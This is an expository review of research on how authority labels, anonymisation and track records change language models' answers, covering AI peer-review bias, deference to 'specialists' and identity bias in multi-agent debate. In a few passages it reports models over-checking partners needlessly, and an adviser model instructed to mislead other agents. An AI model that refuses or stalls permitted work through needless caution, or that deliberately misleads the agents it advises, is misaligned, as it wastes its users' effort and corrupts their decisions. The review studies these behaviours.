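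Blinding would remove this effect, but not a model's objections to the content. Germani and Spitale found that, even with no author given, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan was 56%, compared with 92% for DeepSeek's own statements. The models agreed with each other on most other topics, but this does not show that they were right, since models trained on similar material may share the same opinions.

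Audits of AI peer reviewers have mostly found that they favour prestigious institutions. *When AI reviews science* (2026) added one sentence about a paper's origin to the AI reviewer's instructions. The score rose by an average of 0.25 points when the sentence attributed the paper to a "world-leading lab" and fell by 0.72 when it attributed the paper to a "lesser-known institution". Human reviewers at *Functional Ecology* showed the opposite imbalance, giving authors from wealthy countries a bonus but barely penalising the rest.

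Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from the leading journal *PNAS* 80,500 times for each of five kinds of judgement. They attributed the papers to combinations of 40 invented authors and four real universities. Papers attributed to Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus received lower quality scores in every field than those attributed to Harvard or Stanford. Prestige had smaller effects on recommendations to reject, and most of these were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

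Showing any of these authors' names, rather than none, reduced recommendations to reject by an average of 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate. *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so most of those rejections were arguably mistakes, and showing names may have made the model slightly more accurate. But the experiment included no weak papers, so it can't show whether names would also reduce rejections of those.

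A model can also have a preference that its printed score doesn't show. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that AI reviewers favoured highly ranked institutions and senior authors, and that some of this bias appeared only in "soft" ratings, which are calculated from the probability the model assigns to each possible score. For example, a model might print a 7 for both versions of a paper but assign a higher probability to an 8 for the version attributed to the better-known university. In a few cases, models instead favoured lower-ranked institutions or underrepresented groups, perhaps because developers had trained them to be fair.

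Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no such bias. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with the authors hidden or assigned to high- or low-prestige institutions. Qwen2.5-VL gave the papers an average score of 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with high-prestige institutions and 7.38 with low-prestige ones. The other model's scores were just as stable. Alharbi invented the low-prestige institutions, so the models had no associations with their names, which may partly explain the difference from Howell's results.

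But these models were not sensitive to much else. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models' averages for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 8.1. The models also detected only 12% of the errors Alharbi had planted. Scores that vary so little can't favour some authors by much, and hiding the authors' names won't make them more useful.

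### Labels on right answers

Most tests of how source labels affect a model's answers attach the labels to wrong answers, so they can detect harm but not benefit. A model that ignored every source would get a perfect score. Gemini-3.1-Pro could have stayed steady in Kumar and Chopra's test because it judged well, or because it disregards such notes even when they are right.

The evidence for remedies has the same gap. Kumar and Chopra found a direction associated with authority in general. Qwen3.5 answered wrongly 42.7% of the time after a false endorsement, and removing that direction cut the rate to 5.2%. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the model could still benefit from a source that was right.

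Mammen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when deference pays. In DeepSeek-R1's case, a physician's suggestion added 38.1 points when it was right and cost 35.6 when it was wrong. If physicians are right with probability *p*, following the model's usual behaviour improves accuracy when

38.1 · *p* > 35.6 · (1 − *p*)

that is, when *p* is above about 48%. Phi-4-Reasoning, which was more accurate to begin with, gained 28.6 points from right suggestions and lost 37.9 from wrong ones, so its threshold was 57%. Physicians probably do better than either figure on medical exam questions, in which case hiding their rank would have made both models less accurate. The estimate assumes that physicians' mistakes are spread evenly across the questions. In practice they probably cluster on the hard ones, where the model has fewer right answers to lose, but then more of their good advice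 goes to questions that the model could already answer.

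## Does an expert label make a model's revisions better or worse?

To find out whether an expert label does more good than harm, Tang and Lin counted both the mistakes that models corrected and the right answers they abandoned. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 about medical abstracts, 299 about scientific claims and 800 about contracts. Each came with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. (In 48 of the contract questions the excerpt lacked part of the relevant text, but leaving those out barely changed the results.)

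A model first answered each question from the excerpt alone. The experimenters then tried three separate follow-up prompts, each continuing from that first answer. The first prompt only asked the model to reconsider. The second added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third also described that assistant as specialized in the field. Comparing the second and third prompts shows the label's effect, while the first shows how often the model changes its answer when nobody disagrees.

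### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first. Let *h* be the share of those right answers that it then abandons (harmful revision), and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects (helpful revision). On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so revision changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*) · *b* − *a* · *h*

which is positive only if

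*b* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side is the model's selectivity. Revising improves accuracy when selectivity is above 1 for a model that starts out right half the time, above 4 for one that starts at 80%, and above 9 for one that starts at 90%. The threshold rises because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix.

GPT-4o-mini lost 19.7 percentage points of accuracy in a version of the test where the specialist also gave a two-sentence argument. It answered 91.8% of questions correctly at first, then corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, that means correcting 57 answers and spoiling 254. Its selectivity was about 2.5, and it needed 11.2 to break even.

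In the main test, where the specialist gave only an answer, all five models fell short:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity | Selectivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
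| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The two small open-weight models, Llama and Mistral, came closest to breaking even. Of the four newer models Tang and Lin also tested on 250 questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the break-even point, with a selectivity of 11 against the 8.3 it needed. But it changed just seven answers, four of them for the better.

### How much of the loss comes from the label

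The next table shows the change in accuracy from the first answer, in percentage points. The first two columns come from applying the formula above to Tang and Lin's revision rates, and the last is their own estimate of the label's effect.

| Model | Asked to reconsider | Unnamed assistant disagrees | Specialist disagrees | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.4 | −5.9 | −11.0 | −5.2 |
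| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.1 | −16.4 | −16.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.6 | −9.2 | −6.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.2 | +1.4 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

Removing the expert label would prevent about half of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy loss and all of Llama's. It would not help Claude Sonnet 4, which lost 16 points whether or not the person disagreeing was labeled an expert, and it would make Gemini slightly worse. Claude's result is an average across subjects. On medicine and science, the label made Claude change its answers less often and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points, but on contracts it had the opposite effect.

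The filler text in the main test varied in length, which may have affected these comparisons. A stricter test dropped the filler and attributed the same argument to either the unnamed assistant or the specialist. The specialist label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. Their accuracy fell by 2.8 to 4.8 points, though only GPT-4o-mini's drop was clearly more than chance. With the label, the four newer models changed their answers 2.0 points more often on average. This average effect was significant, but the effect on each model alone was not.

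GPT-4o-mini lost 19.7 points in this stricter test, and the label accounts for 4.9 of them. It would still have lost almost 15 points if the same argument had come from an unnamed assistant.

One likely reason is that models put too little weight on what they already think. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how sure a model was of each possible answer, then showed it an answer from outside. They describe the result as

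log(final odds) = *w* · log(initial odds) + evidence

where *w* is the weight the model gives to its own earlier view. An ideal reasoner has a *w* of 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models they measured had values between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer, or 19 to 1, and a source contradicts it. If the source deserves to shift the odds by a factor of 9, an ideal reasoner would still favour its own answer by about 2 to 1. A model with a *w* of 0.5 treats its initial odds as only 4.4 to 1, so it switches. Hiding the source's name would not fix this, because the model gives the source the right weight but gives its own initial answer too little.

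Kawada and Kellis also found that the same outside evidence could help weak models and harm strong ones, as the break-even rule predicts. Models were more easily persuaded by a wrong answer if they were already inclined to give it. A second assistant built on a similar model may therefore give particularly bad advice, since it will tend to make the same mistakes.

Models may get fewer answers right when they are told nothing about an objector than when they are told it is not an expert. When Tang and Lin described the other assistant as having "no special expertise", Claude Sonnet 4 ended with 82.4% of its answers right, compared with 72.8% when they gave no description and 71.6% when they called it a specialist. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 82.6%, 79.2% and 71.8%. Models apparently treat an undescribed objector as somewhat competent, so removing a label does not eliminate deference.

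### An expert who always disagrees

The specialist in this audit contradicts the model every time, so if the model is right on 90% of questions, the specialist is wrong on those 90%. A real specialist would agree with most of the model's right answers and object mainly to its mistakes.

The break-even rule can allow for this. If a specialist is right with probability *r* and makes errors independently of the model, revision helps when

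*b* / *h* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] · [(1 − *r*) / *r*]

Suppose the specialist reviewing GPT-4o-mini's answers in the main test is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the specialist would correctly object to 117 of the model's answers and wrongly object to 87. At the rates in the first table, the model would correct 33 wrong answers and change 15 right ones to wrong. Its accuracy would rise by almost 2 points, whereas the same behaviour lowered it by 11 points in the audit.

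By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash would gain from listening to any specialist who is right more than about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would need one who is right 84% of the time, and Llama and Mistral only 55%. Adding the expert label helps GPT-4o-mini only if the specialist is right more than about 87% of the time, because the label raises helpful and harmful revision by nearly the same amount (6.6 and 6.9 points). Even with a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the label would add only half a point.

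These estimates assume that a model would revise at the same rates if the specialist sometimes agreed with it. They also assume that their errors are independent, which is optimistic when the specialist is another language model reading the same excerpt. But they show that the audit can't settle whether models defer too much to experts in ordinary use. The audit does show that these models are bad at telling a correct objection from an incorrect one, even when they have the evidence.

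### Reliability cues and instructions to check the evidence

If models can't judge an objection well, more information about the objector might help. Tang and Lin tried adding to the specialist's description either "but they may be wrong" or a statement that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Unnamed | Specialist who "may be wrong" | Specialist | Specialist with a track record |
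|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.8% | 9.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |

Every model moved in a sensible direction, but the sizes of the effects are strange. In three of the five models, the warning had a much larger effect than the record of correct answers. The record is real evidence, if true, while the warning adds almost no information, because anyone may be wrong.

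Tang and Lin also tested an instruction to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the specialist gave a bare answer, the instruction cut harmful revisions from 171 to 76 across three models, while helpful ones rose slightly, from 39 to 45. When the specialist gave an argument, the instruction had much less effect. Claude Sonnet 4's harmful revisions fell from 24.7% to 20.2% of its right answers, and none of the other six models showed a significant change.

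A similar instruction did worse in *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026). There, simulated users disputed a model's answers to exam questions, pushing equally hard whether they were right or wrong. The researchers separated two things that a plain count of reversals mixes together, how readily the model gives in and how well it discriminates between right and wrong users. They measured discrimination as

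*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is how often the model gives in to users who are right, *F* is how often it gives in to users who are wrong, and *z* converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of right users and 50% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of 0.84. So does one that gives in to 50% and 20%. The second model is more stubborn, but no better at recognising a valid correction.

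Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. This mostly made the models give in less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When users claimed authority, the share of wrong users Llama 3.3 70B gave in to fell from 97% to 11%, but the share of right users also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less to both kinds of user and got no better at telling them apart, and Ministral 3B hardly changed. Only Llama improved at telling right users from wrong ones by more than chance would explain, and it had started by giving in to almost everyone.

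Whether it helps to make a model more resistant to objections depends on how often the users who object are right. In 100 disputes where users are right half the time, Llama would correct about 50 answers and spoil about 49 with its original behaviour, but would correct 19 and spoil 6 with the instruction. If users are right in 90 of the 100, Llama would correct about 89 answers and spoil 10 with its original behaviour. Most of that benefit would be lost with the instruction, because Llama would correct only 34.

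The two studies' results on helpful revisions probably differ because Tang and Lin's models had an excerpt to check, while Basta's had only their own knowledge and users who gave no reasons. But a model that can check an answer may still not act on the result. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic problems along with a proposed answer. Models that correctly judged the answer invalid when asked about it separately still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

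### Labels that carry real information

A fair test of labels would include some that predict who is right. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, partly met this standard by including advisers who gave correct answers as well as advisers who gave wrong ones. They told four models that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a question. The expert label made the models more likely to follow both correct and wrong answers. On reading questions, the models followed nine experts to a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine other language models. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

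However, every group was right exactly half the time, whatever its label, so the best policy was to ignore all of them. The models could not have detected this. If nine real experts, each right 70% of the time, independently reached the same answer, the odds that it was correct would rise by a factor of about 2,000, and a model that rejected it would usually be wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge that their results show sensitivity to labels rather than how well models learn which sources are reliable.

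Another approach is to state the source's reliability as a number. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) described the source of a wrong answer as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the source in 1.3% of cases when the stated figure was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%. GPT-5.4 changed little across the three figures, and Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high figures about equally often. Gemma's pattern looks the most reasonable, though it also produced the most errors, because the source was always wrong. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Gemma also moved towards predictors whose stated accuracy was no better than chance, so a model can respond to the number without using it correctly.

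In one of Basta's tests, users cited a textbook without saying what was in it. The book was real whenever the user was right and invented whenever the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have got every dispute right. But the citations made five of the seven models more willing to give in, including the two GPT-6 models, which were the best overall at telling when the user was right. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models were worse at telling this when users cited a book than when they simply disagreed, so for those four models the citation was worth hiding.

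### Track records

A peer's track record is better evidence of reliability than a title, and models can often judge peers by it. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. On a harder set, leading models succeeded more than 85% of the time and two small Qwen models 40 to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), however, giving agents a memory of their peers' performance changed whom they consulted but had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

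A label can also distort how a model judges a track record. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models then bet on which would do better next. The expert and the algorithm each had the better record in half of the trials, but when the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. When asked directly, the same models had rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms.

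These models were from mid-2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests a more careful form of blinding, which hides whether an adviser is a cardiologist or a program but keeps the adviser's track record. In Bo and colleagues' test, that would have removed the misleading part of the description while keeping the information needed to bet well.

At least one recent model seems to use accurate information about its partners' reliability almost perfectly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and decides three times whether to rely on them, check them or help them. The prompts stated the partners' reliability and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 314 scenarios (97%). The other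 six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5% of them.

Those models' mistakes often came from being too cautious. In 32 scenarios, checking a partner was not worth the price at the outset, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Many of these checks could not have affected any later decision. Both models also bought more protection than they needed when choosing a partner's contract, whether the partner had just succeeded or failed. They correctly trusted the partner more after a success than after a failure, but they trusted it too little in both cases.

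### Speakers with a motive to mislead

Reliability depends on honesty as well as competence, and knowing who is speaking can reveal a reason to lie. A theory that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used as a benchmark treats a speaker as pursuing a mixture of two goals:

λ · (benefit to the listener) + (1 − λ) · (benefit to the speaker)

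λ is near 1 for a devoted friend and near 0 for a swindler. A sensible listener discounts a recommendation more when λ is low and the speaker stands to gain a lot.

Models took a speaker's closeness and incentives into account fairly well when the prompt stated them plainly. The researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener, from a stranger to a lover, and how much the speaker earned by recommending a product, from nothing to $1,000. The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with the theory's predictions at above 0.78, compared with 0.32 to 0.72 for reasoning models. But on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements substantially closer to the theory's predictions.

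A blinded model could not make these adjustments because it wouldn't know that the speaker was a paid promoter. A model that is told about the sponsorship but overlooks it does little better, so the case for keeping such labels is stronger if the system also draws attention to them.

A model that fails to spot a bad adviser can do much worse at its task. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six recent models chose among web links, second-hand listings and code changes while another model advised them. Without advice, they succeeded in roughly 70% of tasks. An adviser told to help raised their success rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and one told to mislead them lowered it by 40.6. At those rates, an agent that can't tell helpful advisers from misleading ones should listen only if more than two-thirds of them are helpful. The study had only 24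 tasks, so these averages are rough.

The models had no label, but they could still judge the advice itself. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate how useful each suggested action would be, they generally rated honest advice above zero and malicious advice below it, but they didn't use those ratings when they acted. The researchers therefore built software that collects the ratings, keeps a running estimate of the adviser's value, and follows the adviser only when that estimate compares well with the agent's own ability. The software brought agents with malicious advisers back towards their unaided performance, and agents with helpful advisers kept most of the benefit.

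## Does removing names from debates between AI agents help?

In the experiments described so far, one model gave the answers and other speakers tried to influence it. In a multi-agent debate, every agent does both. Several models, often copies of the same one, each answer a question, read what one or more of the others wrote, including their reasoning, and answer again. After one or more rounds, software takes the majority's answer. The procedure resembles the Delphi method, with AI agents in place of human experts.

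Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that five copies of a model scored higher on average across seven benchmarks when they voted without discussion than when they debated. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, five copies that voted averaged 76.9%, and five copies using the best debate format averaged 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

### Hiding which answer is whose

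One possible reason is that agents give too much weight to an answer because it comes from someone else. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate* with two versions of the prompt that an agent reads before answering again. The ordinary version repeats the question, shows the agent its previous answer under the words "This was your most recent opinion", and then shows the peer's answer as another agent's opinion. The anonymous version lists both as opinions "from agents", numbered 1 and 2, in random order, since an agent whose own answer always came first could identify it by its position.

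Both versions include the full reasoning behind each answer, so the anonymous one hides only which answer is the agent's own. That is enough to blind the agent, because its only record of its earlier answer is the text in its input. This blinding is narrower than hiding a title such as "specialist", since no agent in these debates claims expertise.

In one example, a baby had persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A Llama agent correctly blamed a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, although the peer's own reasoning ended by pointing to milk. In the ordinary debate, the agent reasoned its way to the same diagnosis again, then mentioned its peer's view and switched to fructose intolerance. In the anonymous debate, it compared the two arguments and kept the right answer.

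### Measuring the pull of a peer

Choi and colleagues look only at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is how often the agent then gives the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because the agent may choose a third answer.

An agent that conforms more often than it holds firm isn't necessarily biased. It may have had doubts about its own answer and already thought the peer's more likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers use a model in which an agent's beliefs are points spread over the possible answers. The chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the points. After reading the two opinions, the agent adds *w*ₛ points to its own previous answer and *w*ₚ points to its peer's. It follows that

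conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*

where *b*ₚ and *b*ₛ are the points that the peer's answer and the agent's own had beforehand, and *T* is the total afterwards. The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects whose answer it was.

Suppose an agent starts with 3 points on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on the rest. It adds 1 point for its own opinion and 3 for the peer's, making 10 in total. Its conformity is 5/10 and its obstinacy 4/10, a gap of 10 percentage points in the peer's favour. If the agent can't tell the opinions apart, it has to treat them alike, so it adds 2 points for each. Conformity is then 4/10 and obstinacy 5/10, so the gap is −10 percentage points.

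The identity bias coefficient, which is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, is 20 points here. A positive coefficient means the labels make the agent favour its peer more, and a negative one means they make it favour itself more.

### What changed without the labels

The main experiment used five open-weight models and four benchmarks, with five copies of a model in each debate and one peer assigned to each copy. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which the labels pushed towards its own answers on school mathematics and, very slightly, on medicine. The largest effect was in Qwen-32B on medical exam questions:

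| After a disagreement, the agent | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the peer's answer | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| Repeats its own answer | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Gap | 60.8 points | 2.4 points |

The small gap in the last column shows that the blinding worked, but not that the agents reasoned any better. The setup nearly guarantees a small gap, because both opinions come from copies of the same model and appear in the prompt unlabeled and in random order. Whatever makes the agent prefer one opinion, that opinion is as likely to be its peer's as its own. An agent that chose at random, or always chose the first opinion listed, would also have a gap of about zero.

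Removing names did not bring every gap close to zero. Llama's gap on the medical questions went from 15.1 points with names to −15.7 without them, so about half of its coefficient comes from a gap that should not exist between identical, unlabelled agents. That gap may be due to chance, and Choi and colleagues do not explain it.

Comparing harmful and helpful revisions is a better test, since these questions have right answers. Hiding the labels reduced Qwen-32B's rate of harmful revision on medicine by 64.3% and its rate of helpful revision by 14.9%. Harmful revision also fell by a larger proportion than helpful revision in most other combinations of model and subject.

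Those percentages are relative to the original rates. If nearly all of the disagreements were between a right answer and a wrong one, the table implies that agents who saw labels abandoned roughly 70% of their right answers and corrected roughly 90% of their wrong ones when a peer disagreed. Without labels, the figures would be about 25% and 77%. An agent that was initially right in 100 of 200 disagreements would then end up with about 152 right answers without labels, compared with 120 with them.

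But the overall accuracy of the debates barely changed in Qwen-32B or in the two other models the researchers checked. Copies of one model often agree, which leaves little room for improvement. If only one pairing in ten involved a disagreement, the estimated gain would raise the agents' average accuracy by 1.6 points. The majority vote would have overruled many of the mistaken agents anyway.

### Why accuracy should not change

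Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the labels does not change expected accuracy. Suppose the right answer has a share *p* of every agent's points. Any opinion an agent reads, including its own, is then right with probability *p*. If the agent had *Z* points and adds *W* more, an average of *pW* go to the right answer, so its expected new share is

(*pZ* + *pW*) / (*Z* + *W*) = *p*

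How the agent divides *W* between itself and its peers makes no difference. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

The proof assumes that all the agents are equally likely to be right. It also treats each opinion as a vote, so a good argument counts for no more than a bad one. If agents can recognise the better argument, debate can raise accuracy, and hiding labels that distract them might raise it further. The estimates for Qwen-32B suggest that this happens to some extent. In the theoretical model, hiding the labels lowers harmful and helpful revision by the same number of percentage points, but the estimated falls are 45 points for harmful revision and 13 for helpful revision.

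Anonymity can also cause an agent to lose a right answer. The researchers examined five cases in which a Llama agent began with the right answer, kept it in the ordinary debate and lost it in the anonymous one. In four of them, the agent weighed the opinions evenly and settled on the wrong one. In the fifth, it reasoned at length and never stated a final answer.

### More rounds and more peers

The identity bias coefficient was higher in the second round of debate than in the first, so the effect of the labels seems to build up. The paper contradicts itself on the effect of adding peers. According to the main text, the bias can compound as peers are added, but in Appendix G, Qwen-7B's coefficient fell on every benchmark when the model faced four disagreeing peers instead of one.

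The appendix is the better guide, at least for that model, because it contains the measurements. The coefficient excludes any influence that remains when the debate is anonymous, and four opposing opinions can outweigh one even when none has a label, so a lower coefficient doesn't mean that a crowd has less influence.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured how much of a crowd's influence depends on having speakers. They asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines that all gave the same answer, and asked again. The lines were unattributed, attributed to "Person 1" and so on, or attributed to a panel of expert professors.

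| Source of the six lines | Right answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Panel of experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

When the prompt only asked the models to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their right answers. Seeing a wrong answer repeated therefore caused most of the damage, and removing the speakers did not prevent it. Without the expert label, the models kept about 13 more of every 100 right answers but corrected about 15 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. Their selectivity was close to 1 with or without the label, so they followed bad advice about as readily as good.

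Seeing its own previous answer can help an agent resist a majority. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a unanimous majority on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Response anonymisation is milder because it removes only the label and leaves the answer in view. But in a large group, an agent's unlabelled answer is just one among many, so anonymity could make it easier for a mistaken majority to win.

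### Labels for groups and models

Other experiments let an agent tell its own answer from its peers', but varied what it knew about those peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned no groups, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green". When the peers were from the other colour group, the models adopted their answer only 4.2% of the time, even though the colours were arbitrary.

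This distrust of outsiders improved accuracy only because the majority was always wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the difference between groups. The models then followed their own group 8.1% of the time and the other group 5.6%, compared with 6.7% with no groups.

Labels can also make it harder for agents to reach any decision. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families elect a leader or agree on which members to remove. Neither game had a right answer, so success meant agreeing in time. When agents could see each other's model family, they formed factions along those lines, their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more text on average. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels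 or replaced them with colours, and disappeared when the labels were removed. Hiding the labels took away nothing the agents needed, because the labels had no bearing on the task.

Model names had much less effect in Dietrich (2026), *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, which adapted the identity bias coefficient to a system that rates political statements. Three AI agents scored each statement, and if they disagreed, each read the others' scores and reasons and could revise its own. The agents were either three copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2) or one of each. On scales from −2 to 2, masking the models' names throughout the system changed the average movement towards peers by less than 0.1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Masking them in only part of the system had even less effect. The agents could still tell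 their own scores from the others', so the study did not fully replicate Choi and colleagues' method.

Removing names can't prevent many harmful revisions when agents rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents with the same information switched answers in only 4.1 to 5.2% of turns, even when the debate combined different model families. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools so that they have something to learn from each other.

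### When some agents know more

The strongest objection to anonymous debate is that it may hide an expert. Choi and colleagues tested for this by giving copies of Qwen-7B different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant, and having them debate medical questions. With labels, agents who disagreed with the doctor adopted the doctor's answer 52.2% of the time, and those who disagreed with the assistant adopted the assistant's 64.3% of the time. Without labels, both rates fell by a third, to 34.8% and 42.9%, so anonymity did not reduce deference to the doctor more than deference to the assistant.

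The test could not have shown a loss of expertise, because the doctor and the assistant hardly differed in expertise. They were the same model with different instructions, and each answered about 80% of the questions correctly by itself. The ordinary debate prompt printed in the paper also describes a peer only as another agent, so if the researchers used that prompt here, the agents weren't told which peer was the doctor. The sample may also have been tiny. The percentages exactly match 12 and then 8 out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and then 6 out of 14 for the assistant, though multiples of those counts would also fit.

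If agents really do differ in skill, the proof about accuracy no longer applies. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time and another 90%. Each starts with 10 points of belief and adds 10 more after reading both opinions. In the researchers' model, their expected accuracy depends on how they divide the new points:

| Division of the 10 new points | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
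| 5 for each opinion (anonymous) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| 8 for the peer's, 2 for its own | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 8 for the stronger agent's, 2 for the weaker's | 72% | 87% | 79.5% |

Deferring to peers in general does no better on average than treating the opinions equally, so the agents lose nothing by not knowing which opinion is their own. But they gain 4.5 points if they know which opinion comes from the stronger agent. The identity bias coefficient can't distinguish these cases, so it would count the weaker agent's deference in the last row as bias, even though that deference is sensible.

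Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams whose members had real differences in ability. Each team had four different models, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the prompt named the member with the most expertise on that question. The researchers also tried this in a standard debate. The table gives accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark:

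| Benchmark | Discussion, expert unnamed | Discussion, expert named | Debate, expert unnamed | Debate, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 86% | 86% | 87% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 83% | 80% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 48% | 53% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 36% | 26% | 23% | 47.5% |
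| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 79.0% |

Naming the expert raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks in open discussion and on three in debate. Four discussion teams did better than their best member working alone when the expert was named, and none did when it wasn't. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but most of the gains in discussion were larger.

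These gains probably overstate what a real label would achieve, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. If any agent had answered correctly, the expert was one that had. On some benchmarks, the researchers also instructed the other agents to treat the expert's answer as correct unless they could show otherwise, which may explain part of the improvement. Every agent could still recognise its own answers, so the experiment measured the value of knowing who the expert is, not the effect of anonymising a whole debate.

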